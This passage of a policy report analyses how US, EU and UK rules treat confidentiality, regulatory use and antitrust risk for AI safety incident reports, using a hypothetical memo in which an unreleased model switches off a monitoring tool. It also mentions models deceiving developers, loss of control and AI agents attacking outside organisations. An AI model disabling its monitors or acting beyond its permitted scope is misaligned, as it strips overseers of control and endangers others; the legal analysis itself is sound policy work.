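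Those laws contain the states' special exemptions for incident reports. California's exemption would probably not help even if it survived, because it covers incident reports that developers submit to the Office of Emergency Services, not copies that the attorney general receives from CAISI. A state could pass a new exemption or rely on its ordinary one for investigations. Until it did, a journalist whose request CAISI refused could send the same request to every attorney general who had opted in, and would need only one to agree. Commerce could write rules for the "secure transmission" of reports, but rules about how reports are sent would not exempt them from state records laws.

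| What CAISI receives under the draft | Exempt from FOIA? | Can governments use it against the developer? | Can state attorneys general opt in to receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voluntary report | Yes, under section 5304(d) | No, subject to the doubts about enforcement | No |
| A compulsory incident or internal-use report | Only if Exemption 4 applies | Yes | Yes |
| An auditor's report | Probably, under section 112(o) | Probably | Yes |
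| The developer's post-audit report | Probably, under section 112(o) | Probably, but open to dispute | Not expressly |

### The memo under the draft

The draft's definition of a critical safety incident includes any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". It does not require an injury or exclude tests designed to provoke the failure. If the monitoring tool was one of those measures, the engineer would have to report part A, her most damaging admission, within 15 days. It would then go through the compulsory channel, where it might not be exempt from FOIA and any state attorney general could ask to see it.

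She could leave parts B and C out of that report because, under the draft, the report needs only the date of the incident, information about it such as why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. She could send the test method, the training details and part D separately as voluntary information, which the shield would protect. The government could still investigate the outsiders named in part D, because they did not supply the information and the bar on regulatory use would not protect them.

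A lawyer might also suggest that the developer send part A twice, first as a voluntary report and then as an incident report. The developer could then claim that the shield covered the facts in both. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act guards against this by leaving other agencies' copies subject to the usual rules. The draft has no such provision, which is another reason to add a clause on independent sources.

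### What has happened to the draft since June

The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills instead of filing it as one because it ran to 269 pages and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena. The split put the shield and the reporting duties in separate bills.

CAISI's charter became H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved by 29 votes to 0, according to its *Full Committee Markup*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for it, compared with the draft's $100 million. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, lists voluntary, confidential evaluations and protection of shared information from "public disclosure and regulatory use".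 The idea behind section 5304(d) therefore seems to have survived, though most of the problems above depend on the provision's exact wording.

The reporting and audit rules went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte, Trahan and four others introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. The bill's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), changes the definition of a critical safety incident so that a failed safeguard no longer counts on its own. It instead uses California's category of a model that deceives its developer, which also excludes tests designed to elicit the deception. Unlike California's law, the bill would count stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

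The change could reverse the result for the example memo, because Part A would usually fall outside the new definition and the developer could then report it voluntarily to CAISI. If Congress also passed H.R. 9363 with a strong shield, the finding would move from the least protected channel to the most protected one.

The split could also reduce the conflict between the shield and enforcement. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules on audits and report submission. If audits go to that official and voluntary reports go to CAISI, a shield for information held by CAISI need not affect the audits. But the act would still let state attorneys general opt in, and the under secretary would be in the same department as CAISI. Officials would need to record which office had learned of a fault, and how, before anyone used that information in an enforcement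 case.

By 17 September, none of the bills approved by the Science Committee had reached the House floor. Obernolte told a conference that day that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. He said Congress could combine the pieces into one bill for a possible vote in December.

Two other proposals would collect near misses more directly. H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have NIST run a voluntary programme and a national database for AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws. The Science Committee also approved this bill by 29 votes to 0. The database would help other developers only if they could read it, so the programme would need to remove names or limit access, and the original reports would need to be exempt from FOIA.

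A 2026 U.S. Senate bill, which Senator Mark Warner published on his website in July, defines an AI safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment. Part A could meet that definition without any deception or injury. Such a broad definition is useful in a voluntary system because it lets a company report early, but in a compulsory system it would make developers report a great many failed tests.

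### The case for and against a bar on regulatory use

The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, doesn't mention the bar, although the bar may be the most valuable thing the draft offers a developer. The best evidence of its value comes from aviation, where pilots began to report only after NASA replaced the FAA as the recipient and they gained stronger immunity. AI developers have a similar reason to hesitate, because CAISI can forward their reports to agencies that have made them no promises.

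A bar on using reports also deprives regulators of little when only the developer knows about the fault. The FTC would learn nothing if the engineer stayed silent. If she reports the fault to CAISI, the FTC still can't use the memo, but officials can study the fault and help other developers look for it.

The argument for protection is weaker for information that the government would have obtained anyway. Five leading developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models even though Congress has given the centre no such protection, so they evidently didn't need it to allow testing. They may still need it before they volunteer an admission, because allowing tests doesn't require a company to say in writing that its model is faulty.

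The Critical Infrastructure Information Act also suggests that a bar on regulatory use is not enough to get companies to share information. The act limited such use from the start, yet companies submitted little in its early years, partly because the government had not decided what information it wanted. CAISI would have to show developers that it did something useful with their reports.

The most serious objection is that the danger may continue after the report. Suppose the developer releases the model without fixing it, and CAISI knows from the memo that the model switches off hospital monitors. Under section 5304(d), officials could not publish the memo or use it to regulate the developer, and the developer could refuse consent indefinitely. The hospital would have been better off if an inspector had found the fault than if the developer had reported it.

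Industry also has complaints about the draft, though more about the duties it imposes than the legal protection it gives to reports. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes some pushback against the audits and data-sharing requirements. Those requirements could give a developer good reason to want the bar on regulatory use, since the officials who receive its voluntary reports might also oversee its audits.

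A narrower bar could keep most of the benefit. It would cover only voluntary reports, allow regulators to use the same facts if they found them elsewhere, and let officials use the report to write general rules. It would lapse if the developer released the model without fixing the fault, much like the FAA's exception for continuing dangers. A developer that intended to fix the model would lose almost nothing under these limits.

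## Sharing among rival AI developers and the antitrust exemption before Congress

The engineer in the example also wants to send her memo to a rival developer. Public-records laws don't cover a private company's files, so the developer's lawyers would worry mainly about antitrust law, trade secrets and lawsuits. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 addresses only antitrust law. It would exempt some exchanges of safety information between competitors and some agreements to delay AI models.

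### When an exchange between competitors is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as per se violations, which are illegal regardless of their effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, by comparing the harm to competition with the benefits. A private plaintiff that wins an antitrust suit can recover three times its losses.

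An exchange of information can itself weaken competition, or it can help a plaintiff prove that competitors secretly agreed on something. Much depends on the type of information. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a suit accusing Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room rates through shared software. The plaintiffs allege that the hotels supplied current, non-public prices and occupancy figures, knew that their competitors did the same, and largely followed the software's recommendations. A federal appeals court revived the case in July 2026. In 2025, another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar suit over Las Vegas hotels, although the allegations differed.

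The memo contains no pricing information, and the rival can use Part A, the finding that the model switched off a monitoring tool, to make its own product safer. A judge applying the rule of reason would probably find more benefit than harm in sharing it. The engineer should still leave out the model's planned release date, its training cost and the names of customers waiting for it.

Suppose instead that the two developers discuss the memo and agree that neither will release its next model before March. Their customers must wait longer for a better product and can't get one from the other company. Just Security's article on the bill, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, warns that such coordination could resemble a limit on output, which is potentially a per se violation.

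Safety is a weak defence for such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because antitrust law assumes that competition benefits the public. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes an unnamed antitrust expert who says the decision arguably prevents agencies from excusing a loss of competition on safety grounds.

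Either developer may delay its own model. If the rival reads the memo, finds the same fault and postpones its release without consulting anyone, it has made no agreement. But if both companies postpone within days of the exchange, a plaintiff could ask a jury to infer that they agreed to. Each company should therefore decide separately and record its reasons. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly and keep their decisions independent.

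### What the antitrust agencies have said

Companies once had the same doubts about sharing warnings of cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce antitrust law, found that some companies hesitated because of legal advice that sharing with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. In April 2014, the agencies said in a joint statement that antitrust law was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

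The statement covered technical data, such as malware signatures, not prices, output or business plans. Parts A and B of the memo (the finding and the test method) are similar enough to that data for a lawyer to rely on the agencies' reasoning. The statement offers much less support for an agreed delay. In 2015, Congress went further and exempted the sharing of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law.

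In late 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they had issued in 2000. This removed a document that companies' lawyers could cite when they approved a joint project, though it didn't change the law. The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement, and several think tanks asked them to address AI security in it.

A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge the company's plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Just Security objects that these procedures often take months. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects joint research ventures that notify the government, but it suits formal ventures better than urgent emails between engineers.

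Stanley Woodward, the senior Justice Department official overseeing antitrust work, said in September 2026 that any leading AI developer with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was reportedly considering new guidance, which would explain when the agencies intend to sue. Mondaq notes that courts might find such guidance persuasive, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

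### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Some developers already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced models. Part A could count as a vulnerability, and part D, which lists the outsiders who tried to copy the model, could count as a threat. The engineer could not use this channel if the rival were SpaceXAI or a start-up, because the forum includes neither SpaceXAI nor any start-ups.

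A contract between developers can protect the memo in several ways. It can:

- require the recipient to keep the memo secret and show it only to named staff;
- restrict its use to safety work;
- require the recipient to give warning of a subpoena, so that the sender can object;
- help to show that the sender took reasonable measures to protect its trade secrets.

The contract binds only the companies that sign it, so a judge can still order the rival to produce the memo, and the FTC can demand it. If the rival leaks part C, the training details, the developer can sue for breach of contract but can't make the details secret again. A contract also can't legalise an exchange that antitrust law forbids, and a written agreement to delay models would be strong evidence for a plaintiff.

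The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, says antitrust concerns have limited what it does. Just Security quotes his testimony that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. He said they had not discussed how to counter it.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to circulate warnings about AI security threats. It's unclear whether the center has opened. The sponsors of the July 2026 bill named CAISI, the Frontier Model Forum and the National Security Agency's AI Security Center as bodies through which companies might coordinate, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's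 office. They did not name the planned center, so developers probably couldn't rely on it by then. Opening it would not by itself exempt participating competitors from antitrust law.

### What the July 2026 bill would permit

Senators Adam Schiff (D-California) and Jim Banks (R-Indiana) introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July as S. 5105. Representatives Bob Latta (R-Ohio) and George Whitesides (D-California) introduced the House version, H.R. 9914. The Senate bill would exempt two kinds of conduct from federal antitrust law and from state antitrust laws consistent with federal law.

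First, companies could exchange information or assistance about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". Assistance includes staff, software and data, so the developer could lend the rival an engineer to run the test. Second, companies could agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI to reduce such a risk, if they notified the Justice Department beforehand.

Just Security gives an example of a delay that could benefit the public. The government asks for 30 days to examine new models before their release. Several developers might be willing to allow 90, but each might fear losing customers if it waited alone.

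A covered risk is the potential for AI to do any of the following:

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, through theft, distillation or other means, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure, with a likely significant effect on security or on public health or safety;
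- substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down;
- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes;
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The word "potential" means that nobody has to have been injured, and the definition expressly includes risks that arise in training and testing. Part A therefore qualifies much more easily than it does as a "critical safety incident" under California's law. But the list omits many ordinary harms, so a warning that a model gives bad medical advice would usually fall outside it.

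### Exclusive purpose and internal controls

The companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, which the bill defines to mean that "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action serves other purposes. Engineers who exchanged test results to find and repair a fault would meet this definition, but they might not if they spent half the meeting comparing product plans.

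Agreements to delay a release are harder to judge because they can bring commercial benefits. Two developers that postpone their new models can keep selling the old ones and spend less on computing power for a few months. They would have to show that they didn't agree to the delay for those benefits. A plaintiff's lawyers would look for emails that mention the benefits.

A company that receives information must use it for security and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. For part C, the rival might have to restrict the training details to its safety team. This would be hard in a small company where the same engineers repair faults and train new models. If the rival misused the details, it would lose its own exemption, but the developer would keep its exemption if it had sent them in good faith.

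### Notice of an agreed delay

Before companies begin a coordinated delay, they must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need the department's approval and don't have to wait for a reply, so they could begin the delay the same day. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

Companies that only share information do not have to give notice. The sponsors' summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, says companies must give notice before "any coordinated action". That wording could mislead an engineer who only wants to send a warning into thinking notice is required.

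The summary also lists price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation and boycotts as conduct that stays illegal. But the bill's clause on that conduct applies only to sharing information, not to coordinated delays. The drafters may have limited the clause because a joint refusal to release a model could look like a boycott. Even where the clause doesn't apply, a price-fixing agreement would fail the exclusive-purpose test. The omission matters more for an agreement to withhold a model from certain customers, because the companies could describe it as a limit on the model's "deployment".

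### The affirmative defence and injunctions

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to show that they probably acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill requires. Evidence of purpose comes largely from internal messages and testimony, so a judge might not be able to decide the issue until after discovery.

The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not prevent an injunction if the companies failed to prove their defence, or if the attorney general showed that the conduct was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. For example, the government might argue that a delay by American developers would help Chinese ones to overtake them. If the court granted the injunction, companies that had acted in good faith would have to stop, but they could still use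 their defence against a claim for damages.

### The public-records exemption for notices

The bill would exempt notices about coordinated delays from FOIA, along with anything derived from them that would reveal their substance. It cites Exemption 3 and requires officials to withhold the information "without discretion". Officials could use a notice only for the injunction process, so they could not use it in a deception case, and probably not in a criminal prosecution.

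These rules cover only what companies submit to the Justice Department about a delay. If the engineer sends the memo to the rival and copies CAISI, the bill does not protect CAISI's copy from a FOIA request.

The bill also doesn't say whom the restriction on use binds. A developer could argue that it bars private plaintiffs, as well as officials, from using the notice. But the developer would need the notice to prove that it had met the conditions for its own defence, so a judge would probably read the restriction as binding only officials and let both sides in a private suit use the developer's copy.

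### The Latta amendment

Latta had offered a similar exemption in June as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), has nearly the same list of risks, and the same public-records exemption and burden of proof. It differs mainly on delays and the power of officials.

| | Latta amendment, June | S. 5105 and H.R. 9914, July |
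|---|---|---|
| What it protects in a coordinated delay | Exchanges of information or assistance to coordinate strategies for the delay | The coordination and the agreement itself |
| Who receives notice | The attorney general and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division |
| What can end the protection | A determination by either agency that the companies are acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts" | Failure to prove the defence; for injunctions, also proof that the conduct is likely to increase AI security risks overall |

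The June version would have given companies much less certainty. The exemption would not have applied once either agency had made such a determination, so an official's change of mind could have exposed companies to private suits for damages. The July version requires the government to go to court, and a finding that a delay increases risk would affect only injunctions. The July version also removes the FTC, whose chairman has opposed an exemption.

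The House seems not to have adopted the amendment. It passed its defence bill on 22 July, and Latta introduced the separate bill the next day, which he would have had little reason to do if the amendment had passed. Senators also turned to defence legislation, and Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had secured a narrow exemption in it earlier in the year.

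Negotiators could still add an exemption to the final defence bill, if Congress passes one. Otherwise, the sponsors will have to start again after the new Congress convenes on 3 January. Members of both parties support their bill, including Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the sponsors of the Great American AI Act.

### Sending the memo to the rival

Under present antitrust law, the developer could probably send parts A and B to the rival. Sending part C poses more risk to the developer's trade secrets than it does of antitrust liability, so it still needs a confidentiality agreement. As under CISA 2015, part D should list only the accounts involved in the copying.

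Under the bill, part A would fit the category of AI that escapes monitoring or control. Part B would qualify as information about the same risk. Part C would be more likely to qualify than under CISA 2015, which protects only information "necessary" to describe a threat, because the bill covers any information "relating to" a covered risk if the companies exchange it for the right purpose.

Protection for part D would depend on who the outsiders were and what they might do with the copy. According to the sponsors' summary, Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. If the outsiders in the memo were part of a similar campaign, the bill would probably protect the list. The bill's definition of unauthorised access expressly includes systematic questioning designed to copy a model, which would fill a gap in CISA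 2015.

If the outsiders worked for an American start-up that wanted to sell a cheaper chatbot, part D might not qualify unless the copying created a substantial risk of one of the listed harms. If part D did not qualify, two large developers that exchanged the start-up's account details and both blocked it might face a claim that they had organised a boycott.

### Lawsuits and regulators outside antitrust law

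The bill provides only that the permitted conduct "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of the antitrust laws". It gives no protection against other claims:

- A hospital that the model harmed could sue the developer and demand the memo from both companies.
- The people named in part D could sue over the disclosure of their personal data, unless CISA 2015 protected it.
- The FTC could use the memo in a consumer-deception case, because the bill's definition of antitrust law covers only the FTC's rules on unfair competition.
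- A state attorney general could use it in a consumer-protection suit.

The bill also has no non-waiver rule for trade secrets or legal advice.

Receiving the memo would create a new risk for the rival, because a plaintiff could use it to prove the rival also knew about the fault. If an engineer replied that she had seen the same behaviour, the reply would become evidence too. A cautious lawyer at the rival might therefore prefer not to receive the memo, even if antitrust law clearly permitted the exchange.

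An evidentiary privilege for safety exchanges would help with this problem, and so would a rule that receiving a warning does not by itself prove knowledge. The bill has neither. The bill would probably do more for exchanges about foreign copying, where the information doesn't embarrass the sender, than for admissions like part A.

### Whether antitrust fear prevents sharing

Meserole's testimony is the most direct evidence that antitrust concerns discourage sharing, because he runs the forum through which the largest developers exchange information. Just Security also cites a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, which predicted that cautious company lawyers would not let ordinary staff talk to their counterparts at other developers without some guidance or legal protection. Meserole's testimony deserves some caution because the forum's members would benefit from an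 exemption. So does the Just Security article, which discloses that its authors helped develop the proposal and that their organisation commented on the bill for its sponsors.

Companies also appear able to cooperate without an exemption. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that companies need no exemption for legitimate safety work because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Most of the experts the Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help.

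These views can be reconciled. Kanter may be right that a court would approve the exchange, but a company's lawyer may still refuse to let an engineer send the memo because a lawsuit would be expensive even if the company won. Just Security acknowledges that the 2015 exemption for cyber threats may have changed the law very little, but argues that it was useful because it gave certainty. However, there is little evidence that the 2015 law increased sharing, and rivalry between AI companies could keep them from cooperating even if the law allowed it.

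A recent lawsuit shows that the fear has some basis, at least for agreements to slow AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to coordinate the pace of that development. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies need not wait for one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly supported the essay that day.

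Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four developers on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow down and that the agreement made paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow its own work for safety, but they object to rivals agreeing to do so together (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). In November, a judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from what appears to be the same case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

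The subscribers may struggle to prove that public statements amounted to an agreement, and they may also have to show what they lost. In a recent case about Google's search engine, a federal judge dismissed consumers' claims because they had no evidence that better search options would have been available without Google's conduct. Subscribers who complain of slower AI development would face a similar problem.

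The plaintiffs challenge an alleged slowdown, so the suit doesn't show that sharing a technical finding is legally risky. The bill would not have given the companies an easy defense. If they had agreed to slow down on 12 September, they would have needed to notify the Justice Department first.

### Whether an exemption would shelter collusion

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He thinks leading developers want a combination of regulation and legal protection that would keep new competitors out, which he called "moat digging". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have raised similar concerns. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

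Part of this criticism concerns proposals broader than the July bill. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The July bill lists the permitted purposes and puts the burden of proof on the companies. Supporters of these limits include Gale Slater of American Compass, a conservative think tank. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, quotes Slater calling the exemption "well crafted" to minimise the risk to competition.

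The limits work better for shared information than for coordinated delays. The developer can send the rival a test method and both companies can still compete to build the best model, but if they agree to postpone their models, the delay harms customers immediately. The risk that an advanced model might escape control could justify almost any delay, and the bill doesn't require the companies to show that theirs is no longer than necessary. It also keeps their notice secret, so the customers and smaller competitors who might challenge the agreement may never hear of it.

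Congress could pass only the exemption for sharing. This would protect the memo and leave agreed delays to existing law, but developers that agreed to a delay to give the government more time to test their models would still risk a lawsuit. Alternatively, Congress could keep the provision on delays but require each delay to have an expiry date and a short public notice. The notice would name the companies and describe the restriction without revealing how to exploit the fault. The Justice Department would then have to review any extension, and customers would know which agreement to challenge.

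## Confidentiality in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, the authority that receives incident reports about the most capable AI models can also fine the companies that send them. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute can't fine developers or require them to report, but no special statute keeps the information they share secret.

### What developers must report to the AI Office

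The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that the model could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), requires these companies to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises general-purpose models.

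Article 55 does not list what a report must contain, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the details for companies that choose to sign it. The deadline for the first report runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
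| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The first report covers the events, the harm and the company's response. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguard that failed. California requires only a short statement, so the EU report would contain much more of the information in part C of the example memo.

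The AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and the code gives the Act's definitions priority. A company could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report a break-in that caused none of the other harms.

Signatories also send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. It must describe how they tested the model, all results relevant to its systemic risks, and the limits of its safeguards. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Signatories can't redact the report unless national security law requires them to. A near miss can oblige them to update the Model Report, though it doesn't trigger an incident report. The public gets at most a summary, from which signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

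### Whether a report admits fault

Under the code, signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Commission repeats the point in its November 2025 reporting template. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal compares this with the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

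The doubt is reasonable, because a report can prove a fact without being an admission of fault. If the developer reports that its model disabled a hospital's monitor on 3 March, the Commission can't treat the report as a confession that the developer broke the law. But it can use that date to show that the report was late, and the root-cause analysis to show that a safeguard was inadequate. The sentence is in the recitals, which explain the code's principles, and it doesn't require national courts to exclude a report from evidence.

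### The duty of confidentiality in Article 78

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn in that work. They must protect some interests "in particular", including trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). Because the list isn't exhaustive, part A, the finding that the model switched off a monitoring tool, doesn't have to be commercial to qualify for protection, whereas under FOIA's Exemption 4 it would.

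The duty of confidentiality does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings, so the AI Office could alert hospitals to a dangerous model without the developer's consent. Article 78 also preserves an exception in EU trade-secrets law for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

If officials break the duty, the victim can seek damages from the EU. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), an employee of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche had given the Commission documents about its anticompetitive conduct. The Commission passed copies to the company, which used them to identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. The Court of Justice held the Commission liable, but only for half of his losses because he had also been careless. An engineer who reports her employer through the AI Office's new whistleblower tool should therefore leave out documents that only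 a few colleagues have seen.

### Requests for the Commission's documents

Regulation 1049/2001 is the EU's public-records law. It lets EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, request documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from others. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply.

Suppose a journalist in Berlin requests the memo. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine the developer's commercial interests, unless there is "an overriding public interest in disclosure". The same rule protects the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, so it could cover part A while the AI Office investigates the fault. If it's unclear whether an exception applies, the Commission must consult the developer. It must release any part of the memo that no exception covers.

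The journalist would need a specific reason to rely on the override, because EU courts rarely accept a general appeal to transparency. If hospitals were already using the model, she could argue that patients needed to know about the fault. Her case would be weaker if the developer had not released the model. The override does not apply to the exceptions for public security, international relations and personal privacy.

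Companies that want an EU body to withhold a document have to explain how its release would harm them. In *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020), a drug company tried to stop the EU's medicines regulator from releasing a clinical study report. The Court of Justice ruled against the company, which had claimed confidentiality for the whole report without showing how releasing particular passages would harm it. The courts have been more protective of files from merger and cartel investigations, where the Commission may presume that release would cause harm. The courts don't seem to have decided which approach applies to reports under the AI Act. A developer should therefore mark the sensitive passages and give a reason for each.

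### How the Commission can use a confidential report

The AI Act has no equivalent of the US bars on regulatory use. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), preserve its power to disclose and use information "necessary to prove an infringement". In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the Act.

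The rules can also let a rival's advisers read the memo. Suppose the developer volunteers it, and the Commission adds it to the file of a case against another company with the same fault. That company has a right to defend itself, so its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read every document in the file without redactions. They must not show the documents to their client or use them for any other purpose. The Commission can refuse access in exceptional circumstances, but a company that voluntarily supplies information for such a case is treated as having agreed to this access. A developer worried about part C, the training details, should leave them out unless the AI Office needs them.

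### The first binding requests

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It first used them later that month to demand information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The safety requests asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about ten companies had received the requests, including OpenAI and Anthropic (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

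Both companies had told the Commission about their agents' attacks on outside organisations before the public knew. An official said at the time that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally", as quoted in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The AI Office then judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent its requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

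The voluntary reports may not have caused the requests, because about eight other companies also received safety requests, and the Commission would have learned of the attacks anyway once they became public. Virkkunen also told Euractiv that some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

A binding request gives the developer less control over what it discloses. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a company can be fined for ignoring a request or giving an incomplete or misleading answer. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents even if they help prove an offence, but may not force a company to admit one. The same limit probably applies under the AI Act. The engineer would then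 not have to write that her company broke the law, but she would still have to hand over the memo.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the attacks, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One possible ground for excluding them is Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission could reply that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent inside another company's servers is operating in those conditions. The developers could answer that they never intended the tests to extend beyond the laboratory. The dispute also matters for part A, because the model in the memo is unreleased and its test harmed nobody.

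### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government, but no statute established it. In 2025 it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the government announced that it was splitting up the department and moving the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (*Machinery of Government changes*, an official fact sheet). The institute isn't a separate legal body, so a request for its records goes to the Cabinet Office.

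Developers give the UK AI Security Institute access to their models voluntarily. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) announced one such arrangement, a memorandum of understanding between Google DeepMind and the institute on security and safety research. A developer can refuse to share a model or stop sharing it, although a contract might require notice.

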